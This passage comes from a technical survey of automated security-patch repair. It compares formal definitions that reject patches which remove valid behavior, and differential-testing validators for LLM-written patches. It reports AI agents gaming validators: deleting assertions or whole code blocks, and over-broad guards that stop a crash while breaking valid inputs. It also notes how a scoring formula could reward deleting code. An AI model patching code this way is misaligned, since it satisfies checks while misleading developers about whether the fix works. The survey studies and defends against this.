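| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Build, PoC, project tests | 1,422 of 2,952 (48%) | 680 (23%), judged largely on inputs that used to crash |
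| Liu and colleagues, ContraFix | GPT-5-mini | Build, PoC, regression tests | 77 of 184 (42%) | 33 (18%) |
| Liu and colleagues, AgenticRepair | GPT-5.2 | Build, PoC, regression tests | 103 of 150 (69%) | 81 (54%) |
| 1Password | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | None, all attempts counted | 74.0% of 6,080 | 20.1% |
| Al-Maamari | Gemini Flash | None, all attempts counted | 240 of 319 (75%) | 1 secure patch that broke tests; 164 that were also insecure |

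Reviewers who checked for damage to valid behavior found it in roughly 10 to 20 percent of accepted patches, but in 54 percent of AgenticRepair's. Such damage accounts for about four in ten of the wrong patches from ContraFix and from the 2026 agents, and eight in ten of AgenticRepair's.

Deletion in the narrow sense, where a whole feature or function stops working, must be much rarer. The only direct count is Al-Maamari's, at 4 of 319 patches. The examples that other researchers chose to print are mostly guards that reject too much, results that are slightly wrong, and early returns that skip part of a function. The typical failure has changed a lot, from one resembling patch C with GenProg to one more like patch D with language models.

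Part of the reason is that a language model can write a new guard. Another part is that the validators differ. Most of these studies ran the project's tests before anyone looked at the patch, and a test suite with decent coverage would catch a deleted feature, so the damage left for reviewers to find was too small or too unusual for the tests to detect. Meta, whose generator ran no such tests, is the one that reports models removing code to make a crash go away.

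### Analyzers and verifiers instead of tests

None of these studies used a formal verifier, and only Al-Maamari's used a static analyzer to judge patches. Their rates don't directly apply to tools that rely on such checks, but it is fairly predictable whether each kind of mistake would be more or less common with those tools.

Incomplete fixes are very common when the only evidence for a patch is that it blocks a PoC. In *P2Patch* (2026), 41 percent of runs produced a patch that blocked the first PoC but later failed against another input exploiting the same vulnerability. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set one agent to defend a program while another kept attacking it, and the defender won only 2 of the 117 rounds in which it changed the code. Requiring a memory-safety proof that covers every input would rule out incomplete fixes for memory errors, so incomplete fixes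 should become rarer.

Patches that lose behavior would then make up a larger share of those that remain. If a verifier had rejected all 44 of ContraFix's incomplete patches and accepted everything else, the share of behavior-regressive patches among those accepted would have risen from 18 to 24 percent. The same calculation for AgenticRepair gives a rise from 54 to 63 percent. This assumes the verifier catches every incomplete patch, though a complete proof may be impractical for programs of this size. It also ignores retries after a rejection, which could produce a better guard or a cruder one. Meta's experience with retries makes a cruder guard a real possibility.

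Outright deletion is the mistake most likely to return if a team replaces the project's tests with a safety proof or a scanner. Dai and colleagues' code generation experiments also suggest this, since most of the programs that became secure but stopped working had lost the vulnerable code. ESBMC-AI's correct `scanf` repairs are counterevidence, but those bugs had a well-known fix, so a model could easily satisfy the verifier without removing functionality.

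A team that adds a verifier should therefore keep running the tests, although some old tests pass only if the bug is still there. Liu and colleagues inspected 59 failed repairs in Go, Python and JavaScript and found 10 that agreed with the developers' fix but failed because an outdated test still required the old behavior, such as silently accepting malformed input.

Static analyzers add a problem of scoring. Al-Maamari combined the PoC test with warnings from the analyzer Semgrep:

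```
security score = P × (1 − min(warnings after / max(warnings before, 1), 1))
```

P is 1 if the patch stops the PoC and 0 otherwise. If a file has two warnings unrelated to the vulnerability, a correct patch that leaves them alone scores 0, while one that deletes the code they refer to scores 1, as long as both stop the PoC. The formula probably did no harm in this study. The average of 0.251 is consistent with 80 of the 319 patches scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, so the warnings apparently never produced a partial score. But a repair tool that optimized for this formula could raise its score by deleting any code that triggers a warning.

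Some patches in PVBench deleted a failing assertion and still passed the PoC, the project's tests and the developers' new test. A verifier whose goals come from assertions in the source code could also accept such patches.

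## Definitions of repair that protect good behavior

To reject patches C and D, a validator must check the names that `read_name` already handles correctly. Nobody has written down what the function should do with those names, but the unpatched version handles all 17 good inputs correctly, so the validator can compare patched versions with it. Several research groups have defined repair by such a comparison, but their definitions don't always accept the same patches.

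### Equality on the good inputs

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same result on every input. A repair has to change the bad runs, so equivalence is the wrong requirement for it, though it is sensible when a programmer reorganizes code without meaning to change what it does. Patch A returns −1 for the 239 lengths that overflow the buffer, so an equivalence checker would reject it and accept the unpatched function.

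Most bug fixes and new features have this problem, as Kawaguchi, Lahiri and Rebelo (2010), in *Conditional equivalence*, point out. They propose that two versions should have to agree only on a subset of the inputs. For a security patch, the natural subset is the inputs that the original handled well. Combined with the safety property, this gives a definition of an acceptable patch, where P is the original program and P′ the patched one:

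```
for every input x:   safe(P′, x)  ∧  ( good(P, x)  ⇒  P′(x) = P(x) )
```

P(x) is everything the caller can observe, which for `read_name` means the returned number and the contents of the buffer. Patch E fails the safety requirement. The part in parentheses is a preservation constraint, which requires the patched program to behave like the original on the original's good runs. Patches B, C and D violate this constraint.

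An ordinary verifier can check the preservation constraint. Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Mutual Summaries*, do this with a small procedure that runs both versions and then asserts a formula about the two results. In their example, a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions has gained an option for unsigned numbers, and the formula requires both versions to return the same value when the option is off. For `read_name`, the formula would be:

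```
same message ∧ same buffer at the start ∧ msg[0] ≤ 16
      ⇒  same return value ∧ same buffer at the end
```

This formula covers only pairs of runs that both finish, so the verifier must also prove that the patched function terminates.

Kawaguchi and colleagues' method can also infer a condition under which two versions agree. For patch D, it would ideally infer "the length is at most 8". A reviewer who knows that the buffer holds 16 bytes would then see that the patch is missing some functionality.

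Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, use a confusingly similar name for a weaker comparison. They call a new version "relatively correct" if it fails assertions only on inputs where the old version also does. This is often much easier to prove than full safety. For a function that copies strings, their method proves that the fixed version accesses only memory that the buggy version also accessed, without being given the buffer sizes. But code that does nothing also qualifies, because it fails no assertions. If the assertions are the bounds checks on memory accesses, all six patches to `read_name` are relatively correct in this sense, and so is the unpatched function.

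### Verified repair

Logozzo and Ball developed their definition for cccheck, a static checker for .NET programs that suggests repairs as the programmer writes code. They call a patch a verified repair if it removes bad runs and keeps the good ones. A patch can add, move or delete statements, so the runs of the original and patched programs rarely match step by step. The definition therefore compares them only at the assertions.

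Let G(P) be the good runs of a program and B(P) its bad runs, and let α strip each run down to the program's state at each assertion it reaches. A verified repair then satisfies two conditions:

```
α(B(P′)) ⊂ α(B(P))        some bad runs disappear and no new ones appear
α(G(P))  ⊆ α(G(P′))       every good run survives
```

The second condition forbids deleting an assertion that sometimes passes. In `read_name`, each of the 17 good runs reaches `assert(len <= 16)` and passes it, so each stripped run has one recorded state. If patch B deletes the assertion, those 17 states have no counterpart in the patched program. Patch C keeps the assertion but returns before reaching it, so it loses the same 17 states. Patch D loses the eight states for lengths 9 to 16. The definition rejects all three patches, although a plain check of the assertion accepts them.

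The definition does allow a tool to delete an assertion that always fails. No good run passes through such an assertion, so deleting it removes bad runs without removing any good ones. This makes sense if the assertion is wrong, such as one requiring a byte to be greater than 300. But programmers also write `assert(false)` to mark a line that execution should never reach. That assertion fails whenever a run reaches it, so the definition would let a tool delete it even though the failure indicates a real bug.

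Logozzo and Ball also define a weaker notion, assertion repair, which concerns the outcomes of assertions and drops the guarantee that every good run stays unchanged.

No algorithm can compare the complete sets of runs for every program, so in practice the checker analyzes the patched program again. The patch passes if the number of false or unproved assertions falls and the number of proved ones does not. This test is much coarser than the definition. In the original `read_name`, the assertion is unproved. Patch B deletes it, which reduces the number of unproved assertions from one to zero and leaves the number of proved ones at zero, so this test alone would accept B.

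That mattered less for cccheck than it would for a language model. Logozzo and Ball list the kinds of repair cccheck generates, which include adding missing contracts, correcting initial values and conditions, and preventing buffer overruns and arithmetic overflow, but not deleting assertions. On the .NET framework libraries, cccheck produced verified repairs for more than 80 percent of its warnings. A language model can propose any edit, so a validator for its patches would have to check separately that every assertion is still there and that some run still reaches it.

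Even the full definition doesn't cover what a run does after its last assertion. Patch G, a variant of patch B, restores the assertion and adds patch A's guard but still leaves out the copy. The guard stops all 239 bad runs. The 17 good runs reach the assertion in the same state as before, because the omitted copy comes after it. Patch G is therefore a verified repair, although it returns an empty buffer for 16 of the 17 valid lengths.

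A verifier can narrow this gap by also treating the bounds check on every memory access as an assertion. Each good run then records a state for every byte it copies, and patch G loses those states. But if a patch kept the loop and changed the last line to `return 0`, the comparison still would not detect the change. An assertion about the result at the end of the function would close the gap, but someone would have to write it.

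### Exact repair

A definition that compares outputs does not depend on where the assertions are. Von Essen and Jobstmann (2013), in *Program Repair without Regret*, give one for reactive programs, which run indefinitely and respond to a new input at each step. They write L(M) for the set of all input and output sequences that a program M can produce, and L(φ) for the sequences that a specification φ allows. A program M′ is an exact repair of M if:

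```
L(M) ∩ L(φ)  ⊆  L(M′)  ⊆  L(φ)
```

The left side requires M′ to include everything that M already does correctly, and the right side requires M′ to satisfy the specification on every input. Because these programs are deterministic, each input sequence has only one output sequence, so M′ must produce the same output as M on every input that M handles correctly.

One example is a controller for traffic lights where two streets cross. Each street has a sensor and a light that starts at red. When a sensor detects a car, its light turns yellow, then green, then red again. The specification's only safety property is that the two lights are never green at the same time. The original program violates this property if both sensors detect a car while both lights are red, because the lights then change together.

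An earlier repair method replaced the condition `if (sensor1)` with an unknown expression and searched for one that satisfied the specification. A simple solution is `if (false)`, which keeps the first light red forever, so the two lights can never both be green. Like Kali's patches, this deletes functionality by forcing a condition, but here the tool found it by searching for a way to satisfy a formal specification.

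The definition of exact repair excludes this solution. If cars arrive only on the first street, the original controller works correctly and gives them a green light, so the repaired controller must do so too. Von Essen and Jobstmann suggest this condition instead:

```
if (sensor1 & !(light2 == RED & sensor2))
```

The first light now waits only if the second is about to leave red at the same moment. Every other run is unchanged.

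When the researchers gave their tool about 250 expressions to choose from, it took under a second to find a repair that let the first light turn green. This repair differs from the one above, and it also makes the first light wait if the second is green and only the first sensor detects a car. The original program, as printed, already handles that case safely, so an exact repair should not add the wait. The model that the tool searched may have differed from the printed program.

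In a larger example, a processor had a fault in its arithmetic unit. The earlier method took half a second to find a repair that satisfied the specification but broke the AND instruction, which had worked before. The new method found a correct repair in about five minutes. The earlier method also produced a degenerate repair in nearly all the other examples. The models were small, with at most a few hundred candidate repairs each, so the experiments show that the definition rules out bad repairs, but not that anyone could apply it to a large C program.

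If memory safety is the specification, all the patches that lose behavior in `read_name` fail this definition. Patch G fails regardless of the assertion, because the buffer's contents differ on 16 good inputs. Patches A and F are exact repairs.

### When no exact repair exists

Requiring exactness can also rule out every repair. Von Essen and Jobstmann describe a machine that copies an input signal r to an output g at each step. The specification requires g to be on at least once. Any machine that turns g on in the first step satisfies it, but the copying machine has no exact repair.

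The copying machine is correct on every input in which r is on at least once, and an exact repair must behave identically on all of them. Even if r has been off so far, it may still come on later, so the repaired machine must keep copying. If r never comes on, the machine copies forever and g stays off, which violates the specification.

The repaired machine has to act before it is clear whether the run will be good. Von Essen and Jobstmann prove that when some program can satisfy the specification but no repair exists, the reason is always that a repair would have to depend on future inputs. `read_name` has the whole message before it starts, so it doesn't have this problem. A server could have it if it must answer the first packet of a connection before it receives a later one that may complete an attack.

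Relaxed repair replaces the specification on the left side with a second condition, ψ, which selects the good behavior to protect:

```
L(M) ∩ L(ψ)  ⊆  L(M′)  ⊆  L(φ)
```

For the copying machine, ψ could select the runs in which g comes on within the first hundred steps or so. The repaired machine copies r until that limit and, if r hasn't come on by then, turns g on anyway. This changes the good runs in which r would have come on later.

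The choice of ψ determines how much behavior a patch may remove. Setting ψ equal to φ gives exact repair again, while a ψ that selects nothing makes `if (false)` an acceptable repair for the traffic light.

This choice also matters if the specification has a precondition. One test program was a faulty binary search. Binary search works only on sorted arrays, so the specification was "if the array is sorted, the result is correct". This is true of every run on an unsorted array, whatever the program returns, so all those runs count as good. An exact repair would have to reproduce the faulty program's meaningless answers for unsorted arrays, and the tool found no repair. When the researchers set ψ to "the array is sorted and the result is correct", the tool found the right repair. A preservation constraint should therefore leave out runs that count as good only because the precondition was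 false.

### Violations that involve more than one run

For some security properties, called hyperproperties, a single run is neither good nor bad by itself. For example, checking whether a program leaks a secret requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. *Syntax-Guided Automated Program Repair for Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for repairing programs that violate such properties.

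Their example comes from a conference management system. Before the review process ends, authors should see only the title of their paper. The program also prints an accepted paper's session, which reveals the decision early. The researchers' basic method fixes the leak by setting every decision to "Reject", so no session appears even after the results are public.

Beutner and colleagues define a fully transparent repair as one that changes the output only for inputs that take part in some violation. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. For example, before the results are out, an accepted paper's page leaks information only because a rejected paper's page looks different. Both pages therefore take part in the violation, and a fully transparent repair could change either one.

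The researchers therefore also rank repairs, counting one as better than another if the inputs on which it differs from the original are a strict subset of the other's. Starting from the patch that rejects everything, their tool found one that overrides the decision only before the review process ends. It then found one that overrides the decision only before the review process ends and only if the paper has been accepted, which leaves the pages of rejected papers unchanged. The same procedure could improve any patch with a removable side effect, whether or not the property involves several runs. Given patch D, a tool could search for a safe patch that changes behavior on fewer inputs, and patch A would qualify.

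### Relative correctness

The definitions so far protect the original's outputs. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, instead compare the sets of inputs that each version handles correctly. They call this set the competence domain of a program, and it depends on a specification R:

```
CD(P) = { x : P terminates on x, and R allows the result }

P′ is more correct than P            if  CD(P) ⊆ CD(P′)
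P′ is strictly more correct than P   if  CD(P) ⊂ CD(P′)
```

A repair is a change that makes the program strictly more correct. This definition is meant to allow other bugs to remain. Khaireddine and colleagues note that software typically has about a dozen faults per thousand lines, so a definition that required a perfect program would reject almost every useful fix.

Suppose the full specification requires `read_name` to copy the name and return its length if the length is at most 16, and to return −1 otherwise. The original is then correct for 17 of the 256 lengths. Patch C, which always returns −1, is correct for the other 239. Patch D is correct for 248, since it handles lengths from 0 to 8 and rejects everything above 16.

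Neither patch is more correct than the program it replaces, because neither patch's competence domain contains all 17 lengths that the original handles correctly. C's domain shares no lengths with the original's, and D's lacks lengths 9 to 16. A tool that only counted correct inputs would still rate both patches as large improvements, since the original is right on 7 percent of the lengths, C on 93 percent and D on 97 percent.

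Many repair tools rank candidate patches by counting, as GenProg does with its weighted sum of passing tests. Khaireddine and colleagues object that a score can rank any two programs, even when each handles inputs that the other gets wrong. Under such a score, the credit a patch gets for blocking an attack offsets the penalty for newly rejecting a legitimate customer.

They also connect the definition to reliability, the probability that a program gives a correct result on an input drawn from its actual use. They prove that a more correct program is at least as reliable under every distribution of inputs. Counting does not guarantee this. If half the real names have up to 8 bytes and half have 9 to 16, the original always works, D works half the time and C never does.

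Inclusion can be too strict about intermediate steps. In one of Khaireddine and colleagues' examples, a loop should add up elements 1 to N of an array but adds up elements 0 to N−1. The fix needs two edits, one to where the loop starts and one to where it stops. The original program is right only when elements 0 and N are equal. With only the start corrected, it is right only when element N is zero. Neither set of inputs contains the other, so the first edit does not count as an improvement, although both edits together produce a correct program. A validator should therefore compare the fully patched program with the original, rather than check each edit in turn.

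### Correct results and unchanged results

A specification may allow several results for the same input. *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (2016) had already noted that a patched program can therefore be more correct than the original without producing the same outputs. Khaireddine and colleagues see allowing different outputs as an advantage over regression testing, which checks that old behavior is preserved. They argue that requiring identical behavior rejects good repairs that give a different but acceptable answer.

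The argument is sound if the specification is complete. With a weak specification, the same freedom allows patches that delete functionality to count as repairs. Patch C satisfies the postcondition from the first section on all 256 inputs, because that postcondition ignores negative results. The original satisfies it safely on only 17. Relative to this specification, C is therefore fully correct and strictly more correct than the original.

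Exact repair still rejects C under the same weak specification because it requires the original's output wherever the original was right. Von Essen and Jobstmann describe this as treating the faulty program as part of the specification. Preserving outputs is the better default for security patches, where the only written requirement is often that the program must not crash. Relative correctness is preferable once someone has specified what the function should return.

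The table applies the three definitions to `read_name`, assuming that the tool cannot change the specification. The original assertion therefore still applies to patch E. Verified repair uses only the written assertion, exact repair uses memory safety, and the last two columns use the full specification, which requires −1 for overlong names. The last row is the overfitted patch that rejects only the length used in the PoC.

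| Patch | Verified repair | Exact repair | Lengths handled correctly (of 256) | Strictly more correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reject lengths above 16 | Yes | Yes | 256 | Yes |
| B: delete the assertion and the copy | No | No | 1 | No |
| C: return −1 at once | No | No | 239 | No |
| D: reject lengths above 8 | No | No | 248 | No |
| E: loosen the assertion | No | No | 17 | No |
| F: shorten long names to 16 bytes | Yes | Yes | 17 | No |
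| G: add the guard, keep the assertion, delete the copy | Yes | No | 240 | No |
| Reject only length 17 | Yes | No | 18 | Yes |

The last patch leaves 238 lengths that overflow the buffer, but two of the definitions accept it because they require only an improvement. That is reasonable for a programmer who removes bugs one at a time, but dangerous for a security patch, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining lengths. A validator that uses verified repair or relative correctness should therefore also require the safety property to hold on every input.

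### Choosing between A and F

Patches A and F are both exact repairs, so preservation doesn't distinguish between them. The ranking that Beutner and colleagues use doesn't either, since both patches change the result on the same 239 inputs.

In the table, A ranks higher under relative correctness only because the specification requires −1. If the specification required the first 16 bytes of the name instead, F would be right on all 256 lengths and A on only 17.

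*IntRepair* (2018), which presents a repair tool for integer overflows, makes a similar distinction. A "valid" repair passes the check and leaves the program's behavior unchanged on inputs that already worked. A "correct" repair must also introduce no behavior outside a set of valid behaviors. A and F are both valid, and which one is correct depends on whether that set contains an error code or a shortened name.

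The code around the function can help in choosing between patches A and F. If no caller checks for −1, patch A may move the overflow into a caller. If the program uses names to tell users apart, patch F could make it confuse two users whose names share the first 16 bytes. A repair tool could report both options with these consequences instead of silently choosing one.

### The faulty program as a specification

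A program that needs a security patch is known to be wrong, but it can still serve as a reference, partly because a preservation constraint uses it only on inputs where it did not violate the safety property. There is usually some reason to trust the program on those inputs. In *Verification Modulo Versions*, Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues (2014) observe that developers have more confidence in old code than in new code, because people have tested, reviewed, deployed and reused it. They add that developers sometimes leave a known bug alone because fixing it could cause compatibility problems.

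However, a program can give the wrong answer without a violation. Sarker and Lahiri treat an input as benign if the original program neither crashes on it nor triggers a sanitizer, a tool that detects errors such as invalid memory accesses while the program runs. A correct patch may therefore change the program's answer on an input they count as benign.

They found this in developers' own patches. In one function of the smart card library OpenSC, a variable called `rv` holds the result of an earlier operation, and a negative value means an error. The original code ran its error handling if `rv` was zero. In simplified form, the developers changed it like this:

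```diff
-if (rv == 0) {
+if (rv < 0) {
     free(file);
     if (rv < 0) return rv;
 }
 use(file->size);
```

The inner `return` runs only if `rv` is negative, so when `rv` was zero, the original code freed `file` and then read its size from the freed memory. When `rv` was negative, the original code skipped the error handling and continued without crashing. The developers' patch fixes the vulnerability, but it also makes the function return on errors that the original ignored.

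This patch violates the preservation constraint because it changes the result on inputs that did not crash. But the original condition was backwards, and a patch that preserved the behavior for negative values would have kept half of the bug. In another OpenSC function, the developers corrected a comparison that let a length wrap around to a huge number. They also limited how far the loop could read, which changed the result for some inputs that had never caused a crash.

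The objection therefore succeeds against a validator that automatically rejects every difference, but it is weaker against one that reports each difference for a developer to judge. Sarker and Lahiri recommend reporting, since each difference comes with a specific input that the developer can inspect. For the patch above, the developer would decide whether the function should return an error when `rv` is negative, which someone who knows the code can do quickly. For patch D, the developer would decide whether `read_name` should reject a 12-byte name.

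An explicit requirement should override the old behavior wherever the two conflict. If the specification for `read_name` limited names to 8 bytes, patch D would be right and the original would be wrong on lengths 9 to 16. Runs with those lengths would then count as bad, so the preservation constraint would no longer protect them. Without such a requirement, the original's acceptance of 12-byte names is evidence that users need them, and the tool has no evidence to the contrary.

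## Testing whether good behavior survived

Comparing two versions on every good input works for `read_name` but not for an image decoder or a web application, and proving that two versions of such a program agree on all good inputs is usually impractical. Current systems therefore rely on differential testing, which runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their behavior. What a differential test catches depends on which inputs it tries, what it records from each run, and which differences it ignores.

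### Patches B, D and F under different observations

Suppose a validator sends names of 5, 12 and 17 bytes to three patched versions of `read_name` and to the original, built without the assertion. The table shows whether each patched version behaves differently from the original.

| Name length | What the validator compares | B (no copy) | D (limit of 8) | F (shorten to 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
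| 5 | Return value | Same | Same | Same |
| 5 | Return value and buffer | Different | Same | Same |
| 12 | Return value | Same | Different | Same |
| 12 | Return value and buffer | Different | Different | Same |
| 17 | Return value | Same | Different | Different |
| 17 | Return value and buffer | Different | Different | Different |

Patch B always returns the right length, so the validator has to check the buffer to catch it. The copied bytes are a side effect, which is any change a function makes besides returning a value, such as writing a file or updating a database. The validator can catch Patch D from the return value alone, but only if it tries a name of 9 to 16 bytes.

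This test should exclude the 17-byte name, which makes the original code write one byte past the buffer. That overflow often causes no visible trouble, so the original may return 17 and continue running. A validator that records this as good behavior will report a regression in patches A and F because they fixed the bug. If the validator compares only return values for the 5-byte and 17-byte names, it will accept B and reject F.

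The usual defense is to build the original program with a sanitizer and discard every input that triggers a report. AddressSanitizer, a common choice for C, places forbidden bytes around each variable and reports any access to them. It would catch the 17-byte name if `out` is a separate array. But if `out` is a field inside a larger structure, the extra byte lands in the next field, which AddressSanitizer normally doesn't report, so the validator would treat the overflow as good behavior.

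### Comparing a patch with the vulnerable program

DeepDiff, which Sarker and Lahiri presented in October 2026, compares a patched program with the vulnerable original. It tests for a property they call regression freedom. An input is benign if the original handles it without a crash or a sanitizer report. If the patched program behaves differently on a benign input, that input counts as evidence against the patch.

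A patch that stops the PoC passes if none of the benign inputs DeepDiff tries is a witness. One witness is enough to prove that the patch changed something, but a patch that passes may still have changed behavior on inputs DeepDiff didn't try.

To compare behavior, DeepDiff records the variable's new value after each assignment inside the function that the patch or the crash report points to. Memory addresses differ from run to run, so DeepDiff uses heuristics to exclude them. It also ignores the order of the assignments. It treats any remaining difference as a change in behavior.

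On a 12-byte name, patch D returns before the loop, so the loop's assignments are missing from its trace. Patch B's trace lacks them too. But the trace contains only assignments, so a patch that changed `return len` to `return 0` could go unnoticed. If `read_name` copied the name with a bare call to `memcpy`, which assigns nothing, the trace might also look the same with and without the copy.

The harder problem is finding benign inputs that reach the changed code. DeepDiff can mutate the PoC, for example by replacing pairs of bytes with small numbers. Its more successful method combines a language model's reading of the code with execution:

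1. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reads both versions and works out what an input must look like to reach the changed code.
2. It lists paths through that code that don't crash, noting the line, the branch taken and the assumption made at each step.
3. It compares the versions along those paths. Where they seem to differ, it describes the input, both paths and the visible difference. Sarker and Lahiri call this description a candidate witness.
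4. A second agent turns the description into an actual input.
5. DeepDiff runs the original on that input, discards the input if it triggers the sanitizer, and otherwise compares the two traces.

For patch D, a good candidate witness would be "for lengths 9 to 16, the original copies the name and the patch returns −1". Sarker and Lahiri noticed but did not measure that the agent invented inputs and paths much more often when it didn't have to write out each step.

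Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on 118 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 40 C and C++ projects from the CyberGym-E2E benchmark. In each case, the flaw and its fix were in the same function. The researchers made the wrong patches by altering correct ones, for instance by negating a condition, shifting a bound by one or replacing a return value. They discarded 245 of the 496 altered patches because the program still crashed on the PoC. That left 251 wrong patches to compare with 134 correct ones, which were the developers' own fixes and a few equivalents.

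| Method | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run the patched program without comparing | 6% | Not reported |
| Compare traces on mutations of the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Compare traces on inputs from a model that saw the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Compare traces on inputs from the agent's candidate witnesses for that patch | 64% | 18% |
| The same, but only if a candidate witness has evidence of a visible change | 62% | 13% |
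| Compare traces on inputs from the candidate witnesses for all patches | 71% | 30% |
| Trust the agent's reading and run nothing | 79% | 19% |

The 6 percent and 64 percent results came from the same benign inputs, so the whole gain came from comparing the two programs. A wrong patch usually runs without errors but behaves incorrectly.

### DeepDiff's missed patches and false alarms

The execution-based method missed 36 percent of the wrong patches, but some of those may have had no witness, because Sarker and Lahiri counted a patch as wrong if it wasn't equivalent to the developers' fix. For example, the patch to `read_name` that rejects only length 17 would count as wrong, but it has no witness, so catching it requires more PoCs rather than more benign inputs.

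Sarker and Lahiri attributed 29 percent of the false alarms they inspected to weaknesses in the trace comparison, which can flag a patch just for renaming or adding a variable. Patch F leaves the trace of every good run unchanged if it is written as `if (len > 16) len = 16;`. The equivalent `len = len > 16 ? 16 : len;` makes one extra assignment on every run and could set off an alarm. Many of the remaining alarms probably reflect changes that the developers wanted, like the OpenSC fix that began returning on errors the old code had ignored.

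The agent that executed no code flagged more wrong patches than the method that did, with almost the same false alarm rate. That advantage may not hold for other patches.

DeepDiff ran the 2,898 usable inputs derived from the agent's candidate witnesses, and 1,876 of them (65 percent) produced different traces. For the rest, some of the differences the agent reported may be real but not visible in the traces, and others may not exist. The test also favored judging patches by reading them, because a negated condition in an otherwise sensible patch looks wrong even to someone who can't name an input that exposes it, and the model may have seen some of the developers' fixes in training. Wrong patches written by a language model are likely to look more natural.

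DeepDiff's detection and false-alarm rates matter more when correct patches outnumber wrong ones. Suppose 20 of 100 accepted patches are wrong, roughly the share for the best agents in Team Atlanta's 2026 test, and DeepDiff performs as it did on the artificial patches. It would flag 64 percent of the wrong patches, or 13, and 18 percent of the correct ones, or 14. Of the 73 patches it didn't flag, 7 would still be wrong, or about 10 percent. Halving the error rate is useful, but automatically rejecting every flagged patch would discard more correct patches than wrong ones.

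### Comparing outputs with a correct reference

Benchmark designers already have a fix for each vulnerability, so they can use a better reference than the vulnerable program. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) compare each agent's patched program with one that has a reference patch they checked by hand. The benchmark, released in September, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding code so that a model could not simply recall the published fix.

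The inputs come from two ten-minute rounds of fuzzing. One fuzzer follows the PoC's path through the program and then branches off, which produces many inputs near the flaw. The other explores more widely. An input that crashes the vulnerable program but not the reference becomes a security test, and one that crashes neither becomes a behavior test.

For each benign input, the researchers record the program's output state, such as decoded values, parsed objects or the contents of the files it wrote. A patch fails if any of this differs from the reference. They run the reference three times and drop inputs whose output varies. Unlike DeepDiff, this check ignores intermediate values, so a patch can pass even if it computes the right result in a different way. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta's debugger comparison can reject a good patch for doing this.

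The comparison is useless when both versions reject the input. The chemistry library RDKit, for example, expects a molecule file and reports failure on random bytes, whatever the patch did. For such programs, PatchBench wraps the random bytes in the smallest file that the parser will accept.

Across eleven agents, patches stopped the PoC in 83.1 percent of tasks on average but passed every check in only 45.3 percent. The mean pass rate was 75.5 percent on the output-state check, 79.9 percent on the projects' unit tests, and 95.7 percent on the check that benign inputs cause no sanitizer errors. Removing the output-state check raised the agents' solved rates by 4.7 to 11.3 percentage points, or 8.1 on average. So about 15 percent of the patches that passed every other check changed the output on some benign input.

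Those rejections seem sound. The researchers read all 18 patches by OpenAI's Codex agent that failed only this check and judged every one wrong. Fifteen changed code downstream of the real fault, and three rejected valid input. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code stopped an overflow by rewriting a loop with a new counter, which also changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Another agent, Buttercup, deleted the whole block of code that the network library nDPI uses to extract metadata from encrypted connections.

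The 75.5 percent is not a share of otherwise acceptable patches. The agent RoboDuck passed the output-state check in 60.6 percent of tasks but stopped the PoC in only 46.5 percent, so in at least 14 percent of tasks the outputs were right but the crash remained. Of the Codex patches that passed the full set of checks, 7.1 percent left the root cause partly unfixed.

Guards that were too broad, like patch D, were less common here than guards that were too narrow. In the ContraFix results, by contrast, patches that rejected or changed valid behavior were a large share of the failures. The choice of tasks may explain the difference, since Shen and colleagues selected vulnerabilities whose cause lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. On these tasks, an agent that adds a check where the program crashed will tend to block one symptom and miss others.

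A deployed repair tool has no reference patch, so Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one. One of their own examples shows that this comparison can favor a wrong patch. In the Ruby interpreter mruby, the compiler sometimes fails to pack a call's arguments into a list, and a later step treats the first argument as if it were that list. This usually crashes the program, but if the first argument happens to be a list, the program silently uses its contents as the arguments and computes a wrong answer. An agent added a check that the value is a list, which stops the crash but leaves the wrong answer. When the first argument is a list, the agent's patch agrees with the vulnerable program and the developers' fix does not, so the comparison would pass the agent's patch and flag the correct one.

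### Web applications without tests

Many PHP web applications have no usable test suite, so a repair tool needs other evidence that pages still work. SlicePatch, from Wang and Meng's *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, runs an original and a patched copy of the application. A fuzzer sends both copies the same requests, which it builds by varying the parameters of the proof-of-concept exploit and adding values from the modified code, such as numbers used in comparisons.

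SlicePatch compares the HTTP status code and the body of each response, after removing timestamps and random tokens. If the copies respond differently to a benign request, it resends the request and counts any difference that persists as a regression. The language model then receives both responses and revises the patch. The fuzzer also looks for attacks that still work and for new PHP errors.

In tests on 96 vulnerabilities with seven models, SlicePatch rejected about 7,000 candidate patches. Replaying the PoC eliminated 64 percent of them, and differential fuzzing caught the rest, including 1,046 regressions. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o produced 94 percent of those regressions, while GPT-5 produced one. GPT-5's low count may be partly due to the choice of bugs, since 67 of the 96 were SQL injections, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input, and these have a well-known fix.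 Without differential fuzzing, the number of vulnerabilities GPT-5 repaired fell from 91 to 80.

Wang and Meng found that their testing rejected some correct patches and accepted some incorrect ones. Two correct patches failed because the scripts under test could change permissions or database settings. If a change succeeded in one copy but failed in the other, the copies then gave different answers for reasons unrelated to the patch. Resetting the database between requests would help, but Wang and Meng decided against it because it would slow the fuzzing.

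SlicePatch made the opposite error when it accepted a patch for the photo gallery Piwigo that contained a syntax error and broke the login page. The fuzzer had spent its entire hour trying to log in and found no attacks or errors. Wang and Meng now count repeated login failures as a failed validation. Any validator should confirm that its inputs reached the patched code before it treats the absence of attacks and errors as success.

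Web responses also don't show some side effects. If a patched page still displays "saved" but no longer stores the record, its response matches the original's. This is the same problem as in patch B, with a database instead of the buffer. SlicePatch would detect it only if a later request tried to display the missing record.

### Changed error codes and user-supplied conditions

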